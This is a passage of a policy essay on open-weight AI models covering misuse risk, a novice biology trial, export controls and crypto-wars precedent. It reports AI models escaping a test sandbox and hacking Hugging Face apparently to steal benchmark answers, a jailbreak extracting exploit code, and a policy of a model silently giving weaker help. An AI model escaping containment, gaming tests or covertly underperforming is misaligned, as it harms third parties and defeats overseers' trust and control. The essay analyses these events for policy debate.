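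Computing costs also do little to restrain attackers. As Ord pointed out, someone who wants only a few dangerous answers can spend all of a small budget on them. The 2023 paper estimated that a 750-word prompt to the largest Llama 2 model cost at most six cents.

The paper recommended releasing some models in stages or giving researchers supervised access, with government oversight where the stakes were high enough. It argued that a model too dangerous to publish today might become safe to publish once society had better defences. The newspaper could then get each model a year or two after the ministry had started using it.

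### The reply that defenders need the same tools

Supporters of open weights answer that attackers will get capable models anyway, so restrictions would mostly deprive law-abiding people of them. On the day of Amodei's statement, the chipmaker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open models for defence. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) quotes its argument that defenders who cannot "inspect, adapt and run advanced AI" on their own systems are held back when speed matters most.

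This reply is strongest if attackers would have had an equally good model without the release. They might steal one, get around a closed model's safeguards or download one from another country. That seems likely for a gang with money and skilled hackers, but less likely for a lone amateur, who may have no way to get an unguarded model until somebody publishes one.

The argument continued later in the year at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, claimed open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, replied that both open and closed models have vulnerabilities, and that people can fix the ones they can see. Gilbert's reply doesn't address the risk that a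 criminal could use even a model without flaws to help attack someone else.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face tested this reply in practice. OpenAI was running two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one it did not name, through a hacking test called ExploitGym with their guardrails switched off. The models escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's answers.

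Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who had attacked it, describes how the security team investigated. The team wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they included real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the company's own machines. The team says AI analysis let it do in hours what usually takes days.

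The team mentions as a second benefit that neither the attacker's data nor the passwords and keys it referred to left the company's systems. If someone broke into the newspaper's office network, the newspaper would also want to keep the logs on its own systems, because they might contain a source's name.

Two other first-hand accounts support this one. Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), also describes an investigation with GLM-5.2. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary, in which Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions over four days. The company used open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, to decipher most of the code that the agent had encrypted. OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack, says Hugging Face had already begun containing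 the attack and reconstructing it with open-source models when the two companies' teams made contact.

It is less certain which closed models refused. The disclosure doesn't name them, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter report, says they were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, wrote about the breach in the Financial Times in September. *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, a Chinese summary of his article by 鲍, says that a commercial tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code failed and that Nvidia's extended version of GLM-5.2 succeeded. The timeline refers to open-weight models in the plural, so the team may have used both versions.

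Some accounts give the open model a larger role than Hugging Face did. Fortune (2026) reported that the company used it both to detect the attack and to understand its scope. In its disclosure, Hugging Face attributed the detection to an automated monitoring system that used an unnamed language model, and credited GLM-5.2 only with the later analysis of the logs. Engineers also had to fix the vulnerabilities, rebuild the affected machines and replace stolen credentials.

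The episode is good evidence that defenders can need a model they control, although Hugging Face earns money from open models and so has an interest in saying so. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice, and suggests that companies test any commercial model on real malicious material before an emergency.

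Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by giving verified investigators access with fewer guardrails. But an outside company would still receive the logs, and a small newspaper might struggle to get verified outside business hours.

The breach is little evidence of whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. The attackers were closed models whose developer had switched off the guardrails, so keeping weights private didn't prevent the attack. But GLM-5.2 was useful because no outside provider could block the team's requests, and an attacker running it would have the same freedom. An American competitor says a newer open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools. Wolf wants developers to build open-weight models specifically for defence, but it may be hard to make one that can analyse attacks without also being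 able to help plan them.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Amodei's example of biology has been tested more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers assessed the results without knowing who had been in which group.

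The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Those who succeeded at growing cells with AI tended to finish about six days sooner. People with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

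Hong and colleagues later pooled the results to estimate the effect on a typical task. Their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes.

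The trial found no significant effect on its main measure, but so few people in either group succeeded that it could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result gives some reassurance that AI did not turn most novices into capable virologists in eight weeks, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would matter if thousands of people tried.

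Participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But a trained biologist might gain more from a model than a novice does, because she would recognise its errors. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

None of the models in the trial was open-weight, but their developers had switched off the safety classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, so they resembled open-weight models in that respect. They were also more capable than the open models of the time. If open-weight models trail by about six months, as Alexander estimates, those released in 2026 have probably caught up with the ones in the trial. That makes the result relevant to open models a citizen can already download, but not to the stronger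 ones that will follow.

Evidence from misuse is harder to interpret. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they cautioned against taking this as proof of safety. Smaller crimes may never be traced to a particular model. When Hugging Face published its first account of the attack, it couldn't tell whether the attacker was using a closed model or an open one. OpenAI had noticed the strange activity on its own systems, but no developer would notice an attack by a model running on a criminal's own computer.

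### Alexander's prediction of a ban

Scott Alexander thinks open weights could decide whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because a model can really belong to people only if they hold its weights. But he doubts that open release can last. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face breach as signs that the public hates preparing for disasters but eagerly reacts to them, perhaps too strongly.

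He expects something similar with open weights. Criminals will use an open-weight model to hack people, the damage will reach billions of dollars, and the government will panic and ban such models. Biological attacks frighten him more, but he notes that the median incident in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by non-state attackers killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. The first attack might then kill two people instead of one, and the ban would follow well before anyone could wipe out a town.

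A median is a poor guide to the rare attack that kills a great many people, which is the kind Amodei fears. Alexander himself raises a stronger objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack in the short period when models are only slightly dangerous. The first warning would then be a catastrophe. He replies that more capable models will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should alarm the government in time. The point about hacking seems better supported, given what AI agents have already done. The UK AI Security Institute has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at such tasks, and the lag gives governments some warning of what open-weight models will later be able to do.

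Alexander therefore opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He calls himself neutral and thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong, though he'd be shocked if they did.

The Hugging Face breach hasn't yet tested his prediction, because closed models carried it out. The breach arguably helped open weights, since Nvidia used it to argue for them. But the US government has shown that it can act fast. After a dispute over a security vulnerability, it ordered the suspension of two Anthropic models, which were offline for nearly three weeks, Axios reported. If an open-weight model helped someone shut down a hospital, it would probably have fewer defenders in Washington than Anthropic did.

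If Alexander is right, supporters of open weights have to concern themselves with safety. A ban on new releases would stop the newspaper, which obeys the law, from getting newer models, but attackers would still have the copy used to do the damage. Even if only one attacker in a million had done serious harm, the advantage premise would fail, and the supply premise would fail as a result.

Supporters could reduce that risk by accepting tests for a few extreme abilities, above all in biology. The newspaper would lose almost nothing if its next model knew little virology. Hacking is a harder case, since the newspaper may need the same skills to defend itself. Whoever ran the tests would also gain some power over what citizens can download, and a ministry could be tempted to fail a model because it reads leaked contracts too well. The newspaper therefore has reason to want independent testers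 and a short, public list of what they may test for.

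## Whether a company or a government can take a model away

Safety testers can stop a model before its release, but in June 2026 the US government acted against one that people had already been using for three days. The developer switched it off worldwide the same evening. Because the model was closed, the episode tests only indirectly the premise that no one can take back an open model. It shows how quickly people can lose a model that its developer controls.

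### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they have the same weights. Anthropic lifted some safeguards from Mythos 5 and gave it to a few vetted partners that defend critical software. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older model.

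Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that Friday. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards.

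Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the tests, less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. S&P Global reported that Under Secretary Kessler, whose bureau runs export controls, told Congress the letter was based on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

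The order did not forbid Americans to use either model. But export law also covers foreigners inside the United States. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving them controlled technology counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. Blocking foreign internet connections would not have been enough, because the restriction also applied to, for example, a French tourist in Chicago. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

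In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 p.m. Washington time and was no longer available at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

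### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The public could read the text only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a power over exports that might help military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, though the order applied to foreigners from every country.

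Lawyers mainly doubted that using a model over the internet is an export, because customers get answers but not the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote access to cloud software is not an export. It adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

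The government could respond that a foreign laboratory might use distillation to copy much of a model's ability from its outputs. The Harvard essay replies that the rules don't treat sharing a compiled program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority "plausible" but the facts murky. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the case for acting first and settling the technical dispute later, because nobody can undo the spread of a dangerous capability. That is reasonable in an emergency, but customers lose the model before anyone has tested the government's evidence. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Even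 a favourable ruling, months later, would have been little help to a business that needed the model that week.

The legal doubts about remote access do not apply to a file of weights. The Harvard essay says that access to the weights is probably a release of technology, so the government may have a stronger case for stopping an American developer from sending unpublished weights abroad than for stopping it from letting foreigners use the model remotely. The export rules also exempt software that is already widely disseminated. The essay mentions this as a possible defence for Anthropic, but the exemption seems to fit better with a model that anyone can download. The government may therefore have its best chance of restricting a model before the weights are published, if the courts would allow such a ban.

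### How access returned

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", approved organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline, so the public had access to neither version for several days.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access on those platforms.

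Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future frontier models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

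The government thus gained influence over future releases and kept it after the order ended. Some of that influence may be justified. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent, fair and set out in law. Such a process would protect customers from badly reasoned orders, but they could still lose a model if the government had good reason to block it.

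If the newspaper had been using Fable 5 to read its 40,000 pages, the reporters would have lost it overnight. They could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, so the practical damage might have been small. But they could not have repeated their earlier analysis exactly for the ministry's lawyers. Anthropic also required 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data so that it could study jailbreaks. A newspaper protecting a source might have objected to that even if the model had never gone offline.

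### A model that holds back without saying so

A company can also take away part of a model's ability while leaving it online. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the policy that Andy Konwinski criticised, as worded in the first version of Fable 5's system card. Under that policy, if Fable 5 detected work on developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems used to train large models, it would give less effective help without telling the user.

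According to the card, Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt, use "steering vectors" to push the network's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of fine-tuning. It expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company said it was worried that Claude would help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the policy also served its commercial interests.

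Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, who complained that Anthropic would let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. This is close to the division between "haves" and "have-nots" he predicted in 2023. Another complaint was that the policy could damage trust even among people it never affected. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that an AI researcher could not tell whether a poor answer was deliberate.

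Anthropic apologised on 10 June, the day after the launch, and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In a post that Willison reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, and that using one had let it launch sooner with few false alarms. From then on, Fable 5 would openly pass these requests to Opus 4.8. The restriction remained, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely.

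The reversal shows that public criticism can restrain a company, but critics knew about the policy only because Anthropic had published it. If a government secretly pressured a company to make its model give weaker answers about, say, a ministry's contracts, the company might not publish that instruction. Nothing in the June episode suggests that a government gave such an order, but a company could use the same methods to carry one out.

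### Renting, hosting and owning

The table compares the newspaper's three options.

| Option | Who can cut access | How quickly | What the newspaper can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a closed model | The developer, a cloud company that resells the model, or a government that orders either to act | Within hours, as in June 2026 | Switch to a different model |
| Rent an open-weight model from one of several hosts | Any host for its own customers, or a government that can reach all the hosts | Within hours at one host, but probably much longer at all of them | Move to another host, or download the weights |
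| Run an open-weight model on its own machine | Nobody remotely, if the machine is offline | As long as it takes to find and seize the machine | Load a backup copy onto another machine |

After the shutdown, some suppliers advertised ways to avoid American controls. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and that Palantir told customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Customers who rent from a Japanese company are less exposed to the American government, but the company or the Japanese government can still cut them off.

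American officials want similar protection for themselves. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian quotes a national-security memo that says no company should be able to "disable or degrade" an AI system that the armed forces depend on without federal approval. He points out that civilian users have no such protection.

Having several hosts to choose from protects the newspaper in a dispute with any one of them, provided it keeps its own copy of any fine-tuned version. The hosts can alter answers with the same methods Anthropic described, but public weights make this easier to detect because the reporters can send the same question to another host and compare the answers. Small differences would not prove that a host had altered its answers, since hosts may run slightly different versions of the model to save memory.

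This protection is weaker against a government. An "is informed" letter goes to one company, but officials can send several, and a general rule could cover every American host. Mayer Brown warns that any company offering AI-driven cloud products could face similar treatment if the department extends its reasoning about remote access. Because ownership of AI compute is so concentrated, a few letters might remove much of the available hosting. Hosts in other countries could continue to offer the model unless their own governments joined in.

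A model on the newspaper's own workstation is the only one that nobody can switch off by writing to a supplier. Krikorian argues that export controls work only on something that "lives in one place". He notes that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the week of the shutdown, though he does not claim that either equalled Mythos. Once people had downloaded those weights, the US government could not have recalled them by writing to Moonshot or Z.ai, even if both companies had wanted to comply.

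The police could still take the workstation. The reporters could replace the model within a day or so if the partner newspaper abroad had a copy. The leaked pages would be much harder to replace, and the police would now have them.

### What a government can still reach after release

A government that can't recall the copies can still make them harder to find, run or use openly. Download sites are the easiest target, because most people look for a model on a well-known site such as Hugging Face, which can delete a file if a government orders it to. Existing copies would keep working, and people could share them over BitTorrent, as Mistral did with Mixtral. But someone who gets the weights from a stranger needs to know that nobody has altered them. If the developer published a checksum, a short code calculated from the original file, the recipient can calculate the same code for their copy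 and see whether the two match, but many less technical users would give up.

For people who can't afford their own hardware, pressure on cloud hosts can have nearly the same effect as taking the model away.

A government can control access to models through chips, but more slowly. Restricting sales would not disable the newspaper's workstation, but the paper might struggle to replace it or to buy a bigger one for a new model. If chips needed regular approval to keep working, as in Vitalik Buterin's proposed emergency brake, officials could shut them down by withholding it. A government could require such chips in new consumer machines, which Buterin would exempt, but it would have trouble adding the requirement to chips people already owned.

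Rules on business use may be the most effective of these measures, because officials don't have to find copies of the model to enforce them. A company with auditors, insurers and public contracts will usually stop using a model once the law forbids it. The American measures against Chinese models in 2026 relied on this kind of compliance.

The newspaper would find a ban on use especially hard to evade, because to defend its chronology in court it would have to say which model it had used and let experts repeat the analysis. A criminal gang, which has no such obligation, could keep using the same file in secret.

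## What the cryptography wars show about banning publication

The US government spent much of the 1990s trying to control who could publish and export encryption software, and by 2000 it had largely given up. Some supporters of open weights see this dispute, often called the crypto wars, as a precedent. If they are right, a ban on publishing weights would fail in court or in practice.

### Encryption as a munition

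Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, armies and intelligence agencies did almost all the research on it. When academics began publishing on the subject, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, looked for a way to restrain them. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how the agency hoped an academic committee would recommend legal limits on research and publication. The committee suggested only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers.

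The government could still use export law, which classed encryption with munitions. A company needed a State Department licence for each foreign customer, and approval could take months. No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption at home, but Diffie and Landau argue that the export rules made it scarce there too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a stronger version for the home market cost extra and showed foreign customers that they were getting an inferior product.

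In 1992 the NSA agreed to faster approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that most products with longer keys were still on the munitions list that year.

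### Zimmermann and PGP

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program whose keys were much longer than the export rules allowed. In June 1991 somebody posted it on Usenet, an early internet discussion network. Federal prosecutors later investigated Zimmermann for about three years. The maximum sentence for unlicensed export was 51 months, according to Arthur, the Independent's science correspondent.

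Zimmermann maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that no law settled whether posting a program online counted as exporting it. He added that Zimmermann could have stopped others from exporting PGP only by not making it available. Similarly, a developer that publishes model weights cannot stop others from exporting them.

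Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government didn't challenge it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason, and Diffie and Landau suggest that the book was part of the reason. But the prosecutor stressed that the law had not changed, and advised anyone planning to put encryption online to "check with the State Department first", according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

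PGP supports the premise that publication is permanent, but it sets no legal precedent. The investigation of Zimmermann did not remove the program from the internet, and no court decided whether he had broken the law.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise that would let companies put a strong NSA cipher in their products and export them freely if they used the Clipper chip, which gave the government a way to read the messages. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that his employer, AT&T, had planned to sell a telephone encryption device without a back door. The government persuaded AT&T to use Clipper instead and promised to buy many of the new devices.

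The back door worked as follows:

1. The sender's chip attached a 128-bit field to each encrypted call. The field contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call and a 16-bit checksum.
2. Police who intercepted the call could read the serial number and take it to two agencies, each of which held part of that chip's own key.
3. With both parts, the police could decrypt the key for the call and then the call itself.

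The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless this field looked valid. But it didn't have the sender's chip key, so it could test only the checksum, which had just 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that he could submit made-up fields until one passed by chance. Two people could then use the NSA's strong cipher while the police received a useless field.

The government replied in June 1994. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* notes that the trick left users' own security intact and, by Blaze's estimate, took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call. It adds that people who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably choose a device without Clipper. That was a reasonable answer to Blaze, but critics had already asked why criminals would use a system the government had announced it could read.

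Kehl, Wilson and Bankston call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper in *Doomed to Repeat History* (2015). Blaze thinks it may have hastened Clipper's end but that the project would have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves. Clipper also required special hardware when software was making encryption almost free. AT&T was the only company to produce a full product based on the scheme.

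### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He asked the State Department whether he could publish the source code, a paper about the method and a set of instructions in English, and was told he needed a licence for all three. He sued and won in a trial court, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the ruling two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

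The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Snuffle was a good example because it filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything without a component it lacked. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do. The judges replied that code does not lose the protection it would otherwise have as expression just because it also performs a function. They observed that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech.

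They objected mainly to the licensing procedure, which they considered a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not appeal to a court.

The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not consider all software expressive, and it took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought most people who obtained encryption code wanted to use it rather than discuss it, so he considered exporting it closer to conduct than to speech.

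The ruling soon lost its legal force because the court withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court sent the case back in April 2000, and Bernstein then argued that the new rules were still too burdensome.

That same month, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled in the case of Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court held that the First Amendment covers source code. But it said that whether the government may restrict code depends partly on what the code does, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them. Because the rules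 had changed, the court sent this case back too. Neither appeal produced a final ruling that the government could not control the publication of encryption.

### Why the government gave way

The government relaxed its controls in stages. It moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996 and eased the limits on 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review. It issued the final rules in January 2000, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* recounts.

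The courts probably contributed to the relaxation of export controls. The government announced its biggest concession four months after the Bernstein ruling, and FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) had predicted that the ruling would force the government to rethink its controls if it stood. But the relaxation had begun three years earlier, and it went further than the ruling required. Bernstein had won on source code, while the industry mostly wanted to sell finished products.

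Commercial pressure explains more of the timing. Kehl and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s, experts expected the controls to cost American companies billions of dollars. They credit the outcome to a coalition of companies, privacy groups and technologists. Slate's *The Lessons of the Crypto Wars* (2015) describes strong support in the late 1990s for a bill that would have protected the right to strong encryption.

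That pressure depended on the controls being largely futile. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption too, so an American company that obeyed the rules could lose a customer without making that customer any easier to spy on. In an article quoted by Slashdot's *Open Source's Role in Lowering Export Restrictions*, Diffie and Landau wrote that free software made all software harder to control and seriously threatened the government's efforts to stop the export of strong encryption.

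Commercial pressure and the futility of restricting software already available abroad seem to best explain why the government relaxed export controls on encryption, though the courts also made it riskier to hold out. The futility argument applies to model weights when a foreign developer has published a comparable model, as Chinese developers often have. It is weaker for a model that only one American company can make. Commercial pressure is also less one-sided now. Export controls hurt American companies that sold encryption, but a company selling a closed model could gain customers if the government banned open ones.

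### Whether publishing weights is speech

Supporters of open weights have also made this legal argument. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for NTIA's inquiry, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. CDT (2024), the civil-liberties group that joined Mozilla's letter, said more cautiously that the government might need to tailor its measures to the First Amendment.

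The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the precedents don't extend to weights. In his reading, Bernstein showed only that code can be speech, not that all code is. He thinks a court should ask whether people share the code in question mainly to communicate or mainly to make a machine do something. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read weights that way, so Rozenshtein considers them closer to object code.

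He borrows an example from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to let someone take it apart, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, robbing a bank would be protected as a lesson in bank robbery.

Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, proposed a test that raises the same difficulty. According to *Encryption Source Code* (2000), Tien would presume protection for communication that a speaker intends "to produce understanding in a hearer". A company that uploads weights usually intends people to run them.

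Rozenshtein considers the reply that weights are a kind of scientific data, like the readings of a seismograph, which are also hard to understand by looking at them. He answers that people mainly use weights as instructions to a computer. But he allows two exceptions:

- **Use.** A restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. He thinks this seldom matters because most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud.
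- **Protest.** Someone might publish weights to express opposition to AI regulation. The First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more than necessary.

The exception for use may matter more than he suggests. The newspaper can't safely let its leaked letters leave the office, so a ban on publishing weights comes close to a ban on using AI on them at all. Few users are in this position, but some of them are doing the kind of reporting that free-speech law is supposed to protect.

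Other writers rely less on the comparison with source code. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects a model's outputs because people have a right to receive information and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. Defending the release of weights on this basis would also require arguing that people may produce those outputs on their own machines. After the June 2026 directive, the policy writer Dean Ball called for test cases about the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI. He dismisses reliance on "code is speech" as "copium" in a passage quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

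The law professor Peter Salib disagrees with Barthold about model outputs. He does not consider them protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. But he thinks weaker protections apply when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers. A model that helps a reporter read and write could qualify as such a tool.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) want a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI but see an obstacle to licensing. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, yet they also conclude that restricting open release would be a prior restraint imposed by officials. These positions are compatible if a licence for weights also restricts what people can say or learn with the model.

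Rozenshtein seems right that the encryption cases don't establish a general right to publish weights. But if the government banned publication whenever officials felt uneasy, it would invite the objections that defeated it in Bernstein. Its restrictions would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge if they included defined tests, a short deadline for decisions and an appeal to a court.

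If weights counted as speech, the government could try to justify a prior restraint on national-security grounds. Under the standard the Ninth Circuit described, the government would have to prove that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. That would be hard to prove about a model that might help one user in a million build a weapon.

A court victory would also be of limited use to the newspaper, because the First Amendment could stop the US government from punishing a company that publishes weights but can't make a company publish them. It doesn't bind other governments either.

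### Published weights in export law

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights. A developer might therefore need a licence to send a model's weights privately to one customer abroad, but not to post them on a public website.

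*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong, compares this to restricting "access to the factory while the blueprints are posted online". The comparison fits encryption better than AI. A programmer could build a cipher from published source code, but weights are more like a finished machine than a blueprint. They don't give a foreign developer the data and computing power needed to train the next model.

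In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The exemption was a policy choice that the law did not require. In the 1990s, ordinary software could escape export controls once it was publicly available, but the government withheld that exception from encryption. A future administration could try to withhold it from weights, and a court might then have to decide whether Rozenshtein is right.

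Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The obvious chokepoints are chips, hosting companies and American developers' unpublished weights. Officials have less power over a Chinese company that trains a model in China and publishes it there. If an American newspaper then downloads that model, US export controls can do little to stop it, because the file is entering the country.

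### What a cipher does that a model cannot

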